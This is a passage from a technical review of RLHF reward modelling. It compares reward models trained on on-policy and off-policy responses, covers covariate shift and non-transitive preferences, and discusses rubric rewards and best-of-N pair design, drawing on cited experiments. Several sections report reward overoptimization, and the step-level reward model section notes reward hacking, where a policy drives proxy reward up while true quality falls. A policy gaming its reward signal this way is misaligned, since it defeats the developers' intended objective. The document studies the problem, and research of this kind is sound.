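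*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RL that uses a separate reward model. Both learn from a fixed set of comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's guarantee needs a cap on the density ratio for every possible policy, and without one its penalized objective can be arbitrarily bad. RL needs a cap only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy, because its penalty applies to the responses it currently generates. RL's regret is then at most proportional to this cap times the reward model's error.

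Song and colleagues note that this cap can be very large. A policy only one nat from the base policy can make a response more than 20,000 times as likely, raising its probability to a tenth. The KL radius in their theorem, 2R/β, is also large. R is the largest score in absolute value, so scores between −5 and 5 with β = 0.1 give a radius of 100 nats.

These theorems suggest a formal case for matching. They measure coverage relative to the source of the training data, which is usually the base policy. If the training responses came from the optimized policy instead, its density ratio relative to the training data would be 1 everywhere, and the reward model's error on its responses would equal the training error. But regret also depends on how the reward model scores the responses of the better comparison policy. If it scores them too low, optimization may not move the policy toward them. Training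 data drawn only from the current policy may cover those responses worse than the base policy's more varied output does, so matching reduces one part of the bound but may increase the other.

### When the source changes the fit

So far the reward model has been fixed. The case for matching also requires that a different source of responses would produce a better model, and the theory of covariate shift gives conditions for that. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use, but the rule that labels them stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues apply Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 analysis of covariate shift to RLHF. The shift biases the fit only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule. If the model class contains the true rule and the training data cover all relevant inputs, any source leads to the same answer given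 enough data. The source then affects only the variance, which is how precisely a limited dataset determines the model in each region.

Suppose that quality depends only on length and equals 4L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 200 words and falls back to zero at 400. A developer fits a straight line as the reward model. The least-squares line rises by 2 points per hundred words if the training responses are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words, and falls by 2 points per hundred words if they are spread evenly between 200 and 400. More data of the same kind would not change either slope. If the model could also include a squared term, both datasets would lead to the correct curve, though the shorter responses would give a less precise estimate of quality at 400 words.

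An optimizer that follows the first line writes ever longer answers. Retraining on those long answers produces the second line, which correctly shows that they should be shorter. But an optimizer that starts over with the second line shortens its answers past 200 words, down to zero. The matched model is accurate for the answers the policy writes now but not for those it will write next. Training on responses spread evenly from 0 to 400 words would produce a flat line, which gives the optimizer no reason to change length.

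### The inconsistency argument

Ackermann and colleagues give a general argument for why these errors grow in RLHF. With unlimited comparisons of base-policy responses, training finds the parameters θ° that minimize expected loss on such pairs. Once the policy has moved to π, the best parameters are θ*, which minimize expected loss on pairs from π. By definition, θ° cannot do better than θ* on these new pairs, and it usually does worse if the reward model is misspecified. More labels on base-policy responses won't eliminate this difference, because the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it converges to θ° instead of θ*.

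The policy updates depend on the reward model's scores, so the problem affects them too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training, because θ° and θ* are guaranteed to agree only at the first update, when π is still the base policy.

The argument shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is. It assumes that the true human reward function lies outside the model class, an assumption the researchers state but do not test. If the function lay inside the class and the data covered all responses, θ° and θ* would assign the same scores, up to a constant for each prompt. The loss on current pairs is also an imperfect target, as the length example shows. The researchers note that correcting the reward model for the shift does not guarantee an optimal policy.

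Their correction reweights old pairs by density ratio, using the change of measure from the start of this section. They bound the corrected model's excess loss by a quantity proportional to the largest weight any pair can have. A pair's weight is the product of two density ratios, one for each response. For pairs of best-of-64 winners, that weight is at most 64², or 4,096, but pairs from an RL policy have no comparable limit.

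### Preferences that no score can reproduce

Modern reward models can be misspecified even though a network with billions of parameters can represent an enormous range of functions. Bradley-Terry choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Human preferences need not have that structure, and a larger network cannot remove this limitation.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people who each rank three responses consistently. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

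Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting scores correctly predict each response's average win rate against the responses of the sampling policy, even if they are wrong about particular opponents. When all three responses are equally common, each wins half the time on average, so they all receive the same score. If the sampling policy instead produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A wins about 62% of its comparisons and C only 38%, because both usually face B. The best-fitting scores then put A about 0.48 above B, and B the same distance above C. They predict that 72% of people would choose A over C, when only a third would.

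Their theorem extends this beyond cycles to any preferences that Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce exactly. In every such case, some other sampling policy that can produce the same responses, but at different rates, leads to a different reward model, even with unlimited data. The scores change with how often each response is compared with each of the others, even though the human preferences stay the same.

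This is a stronger reason than covariate shift alone to expect the data source to matter, because more labels or a larger network can't remove the effect. Even with matched data, the reward model may not be safe to optimize. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When B is common, A gets the highest score, and optimization makes A common. Retraining on the new policy's responses then favors C, and the next round favors B. Each reward model is right about average win rates against the current policy, but the process keeps cycling.

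Munos and colleagues propose a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair does not depend on how often the pair appears in training. They acknowledge that with limited data the prediction does depend on this to some extent, because the model is more accurate where it has more examples. The theorem does not establish how much real preferences depart from Bradley-Terry or how much the scores shift as a result, so both have to be measured.

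### How much optimization the labels can support

Aouad and colleagues bounded the gold reward that can be gained with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The bound grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). They constructed a case that nearly attains it, so the dependence on M and K is not an artifact of a loose proof. In practice, the KL budget should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

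The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the responses' gold rewards. This is true of the experiment, which paired random samples from a fixed policy and added prompts in an order unrelated to reward, but not of training data from an optimizer, which selects responses using a reward model whose scores carry information about gold reward.

A simple case shows that the assumption is necessary. Suppose someone who already knows the gold rewards picks the two best responses out of a million and asks for one comparison between them. A policy that returns the winner gains nearly 5 standard deviations of gold reward, and this gain comes mostly from the knowledge used to choose the pair, not from the label. For a single comparison, the bound allows a gain of at most about 1.5 standard deviations, even if every response is relevant to the prompt.

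Developers don't have such knowledge, but they can use earlier labels to choose new pairs. This would not break the bound in the model of Aouad and colleagues, which also treats each response's reward as independent of all others. A label on one response therefore gives no information about an unlabelled one, and M comparisons still involve at most 2M random draws. Choosing pairs adaptively would only use the labels more efficiently. In their construction, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a fixed set, so 300,000 comparisons rank about 770 responses. A sorting algorithm that picks each comparison using earlier results could rank roughly 20,000 if the labels contained no noise. This would increase the gain by only about a fifth, because the gain grows so slowly with the number of responses ranked.

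Real responses are not independent in this way. Labels on some responses help predict the quality of others, which is why reward models are useful. If a first round of labels improves the policy, the second round can start from responses that are better on average, and gains may accumulate. If the spread of quality stayed the same between rounds, one round of 300,000 comparisons could support a gain of about 5 standard deviations, while three rounds of 100,000 could support about 14. Quality would probably vary less as the policy improved, so the real advantage of splitting the labels into rounds should be smaller.

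The KL budget would still limit the gain, because this limit follows from the distribution of gold reward under the base policy, regardless of how the labels were collected. If that distribution is normal, a gain of 14 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats from the original base policy, whereas 10 nats allow at most 4.5 standard deviations. Adaptive labels can therefore help only where the number of comparisons is the tighter limit. For example, if only 1 response in 1,000 were relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a gain of 3.6 standard deviations, which is less than the 4.5 that 10 nats allow. Aouad and colleagues leave the theory of adaptive collection to future work.

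## What happens when only the source of the training responses is changed?

The most direct test of the data source is in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three reward models on pairs of answers to the same 5,000 medical prompts. One used answers by Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they were going to optimize, another used answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and the third used both sets. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in every pair. All three reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers ran GRPO against each with the same settings.

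GPT-4.1 judged each trained policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts against those of Qwen3-8B, a more extensively trained version of the same model. Each policy was also tested on HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by experts.

| Policy | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| RL, reward model trained on the policy's own pairs | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
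| RL, reward model trained on Gemini pairs | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| RL, reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

With equal amounts of data, the policy's own pairs gave better results than the Gemini pairs on both measures. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the 4.4-point gap. Variation between training runs would add to that error, and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. RL with the reward model trained on Gemini pairs still doubled the base policy's win rate.

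Adding Gemini pairs to the policy's own pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points and left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge favors, without teaching it to recognize real medical skill. The unchanged HealthBench score fits this explanation, but Gemini pairs alone led to the lowest win rate of the three training sets. They should have led to a high one if they mainly taught the reward model what the GPT-4.1 judge favors. The combined set was also twice as large, which could account for its higher win rate.

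The quality of the answers may matter more than their source. Both answers in a Gemini pair are usually good, so training only on such pairs gives a reward model few examples of the mistakes that an 8-billion-parameter base model makes. Equally good answers from another source might have had the same drawback. The experiment cannot separate the effects of source and quality, because both changed together.

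The Gemini answers did contain useful information, as another part of the paper shows. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model scored the policy's answers against it during RL. Checklists written from the prompt alone gave a win rate of 21.7% and a HealthBench score of 0.3004. After GPT-4.1 revised each checklist by comparing two Gemini answers, these rose to 26.5% and 0.3163. The Bradley-Terry reward model apparently failed to extract this information from 5,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have trained successful Bradley-Terry models on off-policy data, but with up to 20 million examples. The disadvantage of off-policy pairs may therefore shrink as the dataset grows, as the theory of covariate shift predicts for a model class that contains the true rule.

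### Mixing the two sources

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues varied the mixture more finely. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations. They trained five reward models, all starting from the policy's weights, on about 33,000 prompts each. For some prompts, the policy wrote both responses, and for the rest, the pair came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written. ArmoRM, the gold model, labelled all the pairs.

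| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

Each source improved accuracy on its own kind of response. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and raised it on UltraFeedback by 10.2 points. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the same replacement led to a 1.2-point loss and a 15.6-point gain. A reward model trained only on the current policy's output may misjudge the better responses that optimization is supposed to find. Including a modest share of outside responses seems to reduce that risk with little loss of accuracy on the policy's own responses.

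The last row shows how widely a reward model's scores spread across the policy's responses to the same prompt, after all the models are put on a common scale. A policy-gradient method learns from differences between the scores of sampled responses, so it learns little when the scores are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Going from all on-policy pairs to none halved the variance, which raises this bound by about a quarter.

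High variance makes RL faster but doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit. The researchers showed how much speed matters by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This didn't change the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the altered model was still perfectly accurate by the gold standard. But RL against it raised gold reward much more slowly than RL against less accurate models. Best-of-n would have been unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

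On-policy pairs can therefore help RL in two ways, by reducing errors on the policy's responses and by spreading their scores further apart. Only the first would help best-of-n. This complicates the prediction that matching matters more for RL. If on-policy data helped under RL but not under best-of-n, the reason could be that the policy learns faster, not that it can be pushed further before gold reward falls.

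In one of their variations, the source of the training responses greatly affected accuracy but barely changed the variance. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter policy on the preferred UltraFeedback responses, which made its output more like the off-policy data. The variance was 0.746 with no on-policy pairs and 0.755 with only on-policy pairs, while accuracy on the policy's responses was 56.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

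In both studies, the on-policy pairs came from the policy before RL. During GRPO, the win rate of Zhang's policy rose from 10.8% to 26.8%, so its later answers must have differed considerably from those in the "on-policy" training set. The experiments support labelling the starting policy's responses instead of labelling only those of unrelated models. They don't show whether responses from the optimized policy would be better still, though Nakano's remark about best-of-n and RL implies that they would be.

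### The reward model's starting weights

A reward model also depends on the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues found that PPO performed poorly when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, and their detailed results let us separate this effect from that of the training data. The policy was always Tulu 3 8B SFT. The five reward models below all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of preference pairs.

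| Starting weights | Training data | Benchmark score | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

Changing only the reward model's starting weights from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the PPO result by 3.1 points with the Tulu data and by 5.9 points with the combined data. With the combined data, PPO barely improved on the policy's initial score of 54.1. But the same change raised the best-of-16 result by 1.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. A lower KL penalty did not close the gap under PPO.

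Changing only the data gave a different pattern. With Tulu weights, switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowered the PPO result by 1.0 point and the best-of-16 result by 4.4 points. The two columns average different sets of tasks, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that best-of-n tolerates mismatched data better than RL does. The PPO drop is also close to the noise, since another reward model with the same listed settings as the one in the first row scored 60.3 instead of 59.5.

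The comparison of datasets does not isolate the effect of the response source, because the Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs and the Skywork collection 80,000, and they also differ in prompts and labels. Some responses in the Tulu pairs came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model used to start the PPO runs and to generate the candidates for best-of-16 sampling. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs did not hurt performance under either optimizer when the reward model had Tulu weights. With Llama weights, it raised the best-of-16 result by 1.7 points but lowered the PPO result by 1.9.

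Malik and colleagues also found a possible reason for the effect of lineage. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its relatives, higher than other reward models did. Training data had a separate effect, with reward models trained on Tulu pairs ranking Tulu responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork pairs did. Under PPO, a Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama-like responses without making its answers better. Best-of-16 is less prone to this problem because it can only choose among Tulu's own answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

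Each of the earlier comparisons used the same starting weights for all of its reward models, so the lineage effect doesn't undermine either one. But Zhang and colleagues paired a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen policy, which may have lowered all three of their results.

### One reward model, several policies

A reward model may suit one policy and not another for reasons other than lineage. Razin and colleagues proved this as a general result with a simple construction. Suppose there are two excellent responses, A and B, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives a high score only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B improves quickly with the first reward model. With the second, nearly all its samples get the same low score, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The second reward model works better for a policy that writes B but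 not A, even though the two policies can have the same average quality at the start.

They then trained several policies against four public reward models, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in gold reward, 0.320, for Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. For the official instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, it gave the smallest gain, 0.097, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave 0.124. Both policies came from the same pretrained model, so the difference in fine-tuning was enough to change which reward model worked best.

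These rankings also depend on the RL algorithm. With GRPO instead of RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the first policy, and all four reward models gave gains between 0.274 and 0.290. An advantage found for one data source may likewise not carry over to another RL algorithm.

In their results, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. With the UltraFeedback-tuned Llama policy, its proxy reward rose by 0.898, the most of any reward model, but gold reward rose by only 0.274.

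### Which responses make a good test?

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, and that how accuracy is measured strongly affects how well it predicts the outcome. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that variety in the sources of test responses matters more than existing benchmarks, which often use only one or two sources, would suggest. If a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, one might instead have expected a test built from that policy's own responses to predict it best.

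They studied 14 reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. To measure overoptimization, they ran best-of-n with n up to 1,024 and fitted the curve from Gao's scaling law to the results for the proxy and for the true reward. Their measure is

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

A γ near zero means optimizing the proxy works about as well as optimizing the true reward. The researchers then built 16 kinds of test and checked how well a reward model's score on each predicted its γ.

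In the simplest tests, the reward model had to score one correct solution above one incorrect solution. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, test scores explained 50% of the variation in γ when the incorrect solutions all came from Gemma2-27B, and 68% when they came from Qwen1.5-7B. Drawing them at random from several models raised this to 82%. The best design, with three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem from various models, reached 94%.

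More responses helped only when they differed in more than style. The test explained 92% of the variation when the three incorrect solutions came from different models, but only 21% when they were restyled versions of a single GPT-4o answer.

These results show that a varied set of responses makes a better test than responses from one arbitrary model. They don't show that it is a better test than responses from the policy, because Kim and colleagues didn't include the policies they optimized among the single-source tests. The study also covered only test data, which has to reveal which reward models have learned what distinguishes good responses but doesn't have to teach them that.

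The tests that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO performance. One design explained almost 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO performance, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on strictly correct rankings. This agrees with Razin's finding about reward variance and is another reason to measure a reward model's robustness separately for each optimizer.

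### Step-level reward models

Mathematics also provides comparisons in which a reward model trained on one language model's solutions guides a different language model. A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores partial solutions as well as finished ones. To train it without human labels, developers have a language model complete each partial solution many times and use the share of correct completions as the target score. The choice of language model therefore affects the labels as well as the responses.

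*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error. Let r(c) be the score for a partial solution c. Let q₁(c) be the chance that the model behind the training data completes it correctly, and q₂(c) the chance for the model that will use the scores. Then

r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

Suppose the first model would complete a solution correctly 20% of the time and the second model 80% of the time. A reward model that perfectly predicts the first model's success scores the solution 0.2, which is 0.6 too low for the second model. More training data from the first model can shrink only the first bracket.

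Changing the source of the responses can also change the rule that produces a step-level model's labels, which makes this a different problem from covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Ordinary reward models largely avoid it because a person judging a finished answer can apply the same standard whichever model wrote it. Evidence from step-level models may therefore exaggerate how much a change of source harms an ordinary reward model.

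Even so, step-level reward models do transfer to some extent. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained them on solutions by Mistral-MetaMath-7B and used them for best-of-n on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a stronger model. The gains were smaller than on Mistral's own solutions. The paper's explanation is that the reward model learned to give low scores to steps the weaker model could not recover from, even if the stronger one could. But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes for best-of-n to correct, which would reduce the gains with any reward model. In another test, a reward model trained on DeepSeek solutions helped select answers from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. The researchers also observed reward hacking when a reward model trained on a weaker model's data guided a stronger policy.

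Too little data can produce the same symptoms as data from a mismatched source. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a policy trained against a step-level reward model that had learned from 10,000 attempts at a task. The proxy reward kept rising on validation data while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper offers two explanations: the policy had moved too far from the reward model's training data, or 10,000 attempts were too few for the reward model to generalize. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising. Reward models that share a data source can evidently share its gaps, as Nakano's team had found with their validation model.

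### A crossed experiment

None of the experiments above tests Nakano's hypothesis directly. Zhang's comparison changes both the source and the quality of the responses. Razin's uses equal numbers of prompts but compares a small policy's output with a varied collection from other models. Malik's includes both optimizers, but its two datasets differ in size, prompts and labels. No study here trains one reward model on best-of-n winners and another on RL samples, then runs both optimizers against each.

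Such an experiment could start with one base policy and one initial reward model. The researchers would optimize against that reward model with best-of-n and with RL, stopping each method when its responses reached the same average gold reward. They would label the same number of response pairs from each method and train a new reward model on each set, using the same prompts and starting weights. They would then run both optimizers from the base policy against each new reward model.

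Let G(data, optimizer) be the highest gold reward reached in each of the four combinations. The quantity of interest is

[G(RL, RL) − G(best-of-n, RL)] − [G(RL, best-of-n) − G(best-of-n, best-of-n)].

The result is positive if matching matters, and close to zero if RL samples are better training data for any optimizer. The researchers would also need to record the whole curve of gold reward, including after its peak, to distinguish a more robust reward model from one that only makes RL faster.

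The two datasets could have the same average quality and still not be comparable, because one optimizer's responses might vary more in quality, which would make its pairs easier to label and learn from. With a gold model, the researchers could group pairs by the gold scores of their two responses and draw the same number from each group for both datasets.

Both datasets would also need the same supply of ordinary base-policy pairs, because each optimizer starts from the base policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's reward from the frozen model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. This shows that data from an earlier run of an optimizer may not cover what a new run of the same optimizer will try.

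The experiment would require training many reward models, because its result combines four noisy measurements. In Malik's study, the two reward models with the same settings differed by 0.8 points after PPO, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points between runs. If all four combinations were equally noisy, it would take about six independently trained reward models per combination for a one-point effect to be twice its standard error. Razin and colleagues ran RL three times against each reward model but trained only one reward model per mixture, so their error bars leave out variation in reward model training.

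## Which responses should be labelled?

A developer who knows which optimizer will run can spend a fixed labelling budget on the responses where accurate scores matter most for that optimizer. Zhang and colleagues, who compared on-policy with off-policy pairs on medical prompts, proved that when a policy exactly solves the KL-penalized RL objective, scoring errors on the highest-reward responses do far more damage than errors elsewhere.

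### Errors at the top cost the most

Give each base-policy response to a prompt its true percentile, the share of base responses that are worse. Suppose the reward model also scores by percentile but puts some responses in the wrong order. Let g(u) be the true percentile of the response that the reward model places at percentile u, so that a perfect model has g(u) = u. After optimization with KL coefficient β, the average true percentile of the policy's responses is

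∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

This is also the policy's win rate against the base policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, because reordering the responses leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. A wrong order therefore changes the policy's gain but not its KL divergence from the base policy.

The exponential weighting determines which errors matter. At β = 0.1 (1.3 nats), the top 10% of responses by proxy score get 63% of the weight, and the bottom half get 0.7%. For best-of-n, the weight is n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, and at n = 64 the top 10% get 99.9%.

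Zhang and colleagues computed win rates for reward models that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses and rank all others correctly. The formula gives these values when the reversed part is half of all responses:

| β | KL (nats) | Perfect ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 95% | 55% |
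| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Reversing the order of the top half of responses produces the familiar overoptimization curve, which ends near the base policy's 50% win rate, while reversing the bottom half hardly matters. In the simulations, a reward model that ordered only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

"Highest-reward" has to mean highest by proxy score, because the weight depends on u. The simulated reversals keep bad responses at the bottom. If the worst 1% of responses instead got the highest scores and the rest stayed in the right order, the win rate would drop from 90% to 81% at β = 0.1 and from 99% to 37% at β = 0.01. A reward model therefore has to keep bad responses out of the top scores as well as rank the good responses there correctly, and labelling only excellent responses helps only with the ranking.

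The theorem also assumes that equally good responses get equal scores. Real reward models break this assumption whenever they give the longer of two equally good responses a higher score.

### Borrowing excellent responses

Excellent responses are rare under the base policy. Only 1 in 100 random pairs has both responses in the top tenth, so 5,000 random pairs include about 50 such comparisons. A stronger model can supply as many as needed, but a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on them may learn the stronger model's style instead of quality. Zhang's team suspected this had happened with the Gemini pairs.

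Their remedy limits what the reward can depend on by using the checklists from the previous section, which they call rubrics. Each yes-or-no criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. GPT-4.1 can revise a rubric repeatedly. Each round scores a pool of candidate responses with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 then refines the rubric to tell the two highest-scoring responses apart.

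One prompt described a girl with repeated pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two Gemini answers named the right diagnosis, a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging, which only one did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The table shows the results of RL with increasingly refined rubrics. The last two columns give the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs from Qwen3-8B (strong) and from the base policy (weak), with ties counted as errors.

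| Responses used to revise the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.3004 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.2912 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.3163 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.3348 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
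| Four pairs, 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.3513 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The two single-pair rows support the theorem. Replacing the Flash-Lite pair with a Gemini 2.5 Pro pair made the rubric better on strong pairs and slightly worse on weak ones, and RL improved. The last row fits less well because a more varied pool improved RL further even though accuracy on strong pairs fell slightly.

In longer training runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the iterated, varied rubrics declined much later.

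GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, which favors all the rubric methods, although the HealthBench scores use criteria written by experts. For each prompt, the method also uses information from GPT-4.1 that a preference label doesn't contain.

### The best and worst of N

Another way to get better responses is to search for them among the policy's own samples. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this idea, trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. The model then picked the best and worst of 64 sampled responses to each remaining prompt, and these pairs, which needed no new human labels, were added to the human data. A reward model trained on the mixture then picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a separate preference model compared its choices with single samples from the base policy.

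| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of N and a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The results of RL also improved. When GPT-4 compared the final policies directly, the one trained against the West-of-N reward model beat one whose reward model had learned from the full set of human comparisons, twice as many as the West-of-N model had used.

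Pace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to using on-policy responses. The policy was orders of magnitude less likely to produce the human dataset's responses than the West-of-N responses, and dropping the least likely West-of-N pairs improved the best-of-64 results further. But pairs of two random samples were also on-policy and didn't help. The preference model often mislabels two similar responses but seldom confuses the best of 64 with the worst.

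The researchers proved that if the preference model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the label on the best and worst of a very large sample is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. An error bound with no exceptions is a strong condition, because a sample with large enough N should eventually include a few badly overrated responses, which would then be labelled as the best. They saw no sign of this up to N = 64.

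Accuracy on held-out human pairs predicted these results poorly. Adding the best of N and a random sample lowered accuracy but raised the best-of-64 win rate. Further rounds of self-training on samples from the RL policy did the same.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

In West-of-N a model chooses the pairs and supplies the labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze the case in which the choice of the best response is always correct. Their simplest design pairs the best of N draws from the base policy with one separate draw. The odds of seeing y preferred to y′, instead of the reverse, are

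P_BoN(y) · P_base(y′) / [P_BoN(y′) · P_base(y)].

The logarithm of these odds is a quantity for y minus the same quantity for y′, which is the form the Bradley-Terry model requires. With unlimited data, the learned reward is therefore

r(y) = log[P_BoN(y) / P_base(y)] + constant.

This reward is the logarithm of best-of-N's density ratio. When each response has a tiny probability, the reward equals (N − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the share of base responses worse than y. It rises with F, so it keeps the true ranking for every N.

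The margin, the difference between two responses' scores, grows with N. Between the 90th- and 50th-percentile responses, it is (N − 1) · log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. The reward model trained with N = 2 predicts a 64% chance that the better response wins, and the one trained with N = 8 predicts 98%. The two responses are the same, so the larger margin reflects how the developer built the pairs rather than how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

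This difference affects RL but not best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Putting the learned reward into the exact RL solution gives a policy identical to best-of-m, with m = 1 + (N − 1)/β. At β = 0.1, pairs built with N = 2 lead to best-of-11 and pairs built with N = 8 lead to best-of-71. A developer who increases N without increasing β therefore makes the optimizer stronger.

In practice both responses usually come from the same N draws. The preferred one is then always truly better, so the loss keeps falling as the margins grow and has no finite solution unless the scores are limited. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the simple design as N grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the best response is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst.

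### Wide margins or many links

With limited data, a wide margin between two responses helps because it takes a larger estimation error to reverse their order. But a large N also reduces the variety of comparisons. As N grows, nearly every comparison includes the best response. If the dataset pairs the best of N with the worst, most comparisons are eventually between the same two responses. Two middling responses that are never compared with each other can be ranked only indirectly.

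In the simple design, 73% of pairs have both responses below the 90th percentile when N = 2. That share falls to 39% at N = 8 and to 0.1% at N = 64.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are easy to get and generating responses uses most of the budget. In a synthetic test with up to 131,072 pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 did at least as well, and at the largest size it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

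With responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labels from a public reward model, larger N again helped on small datasets. As the datasets grew, N = 2 caught up but never did better. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses.

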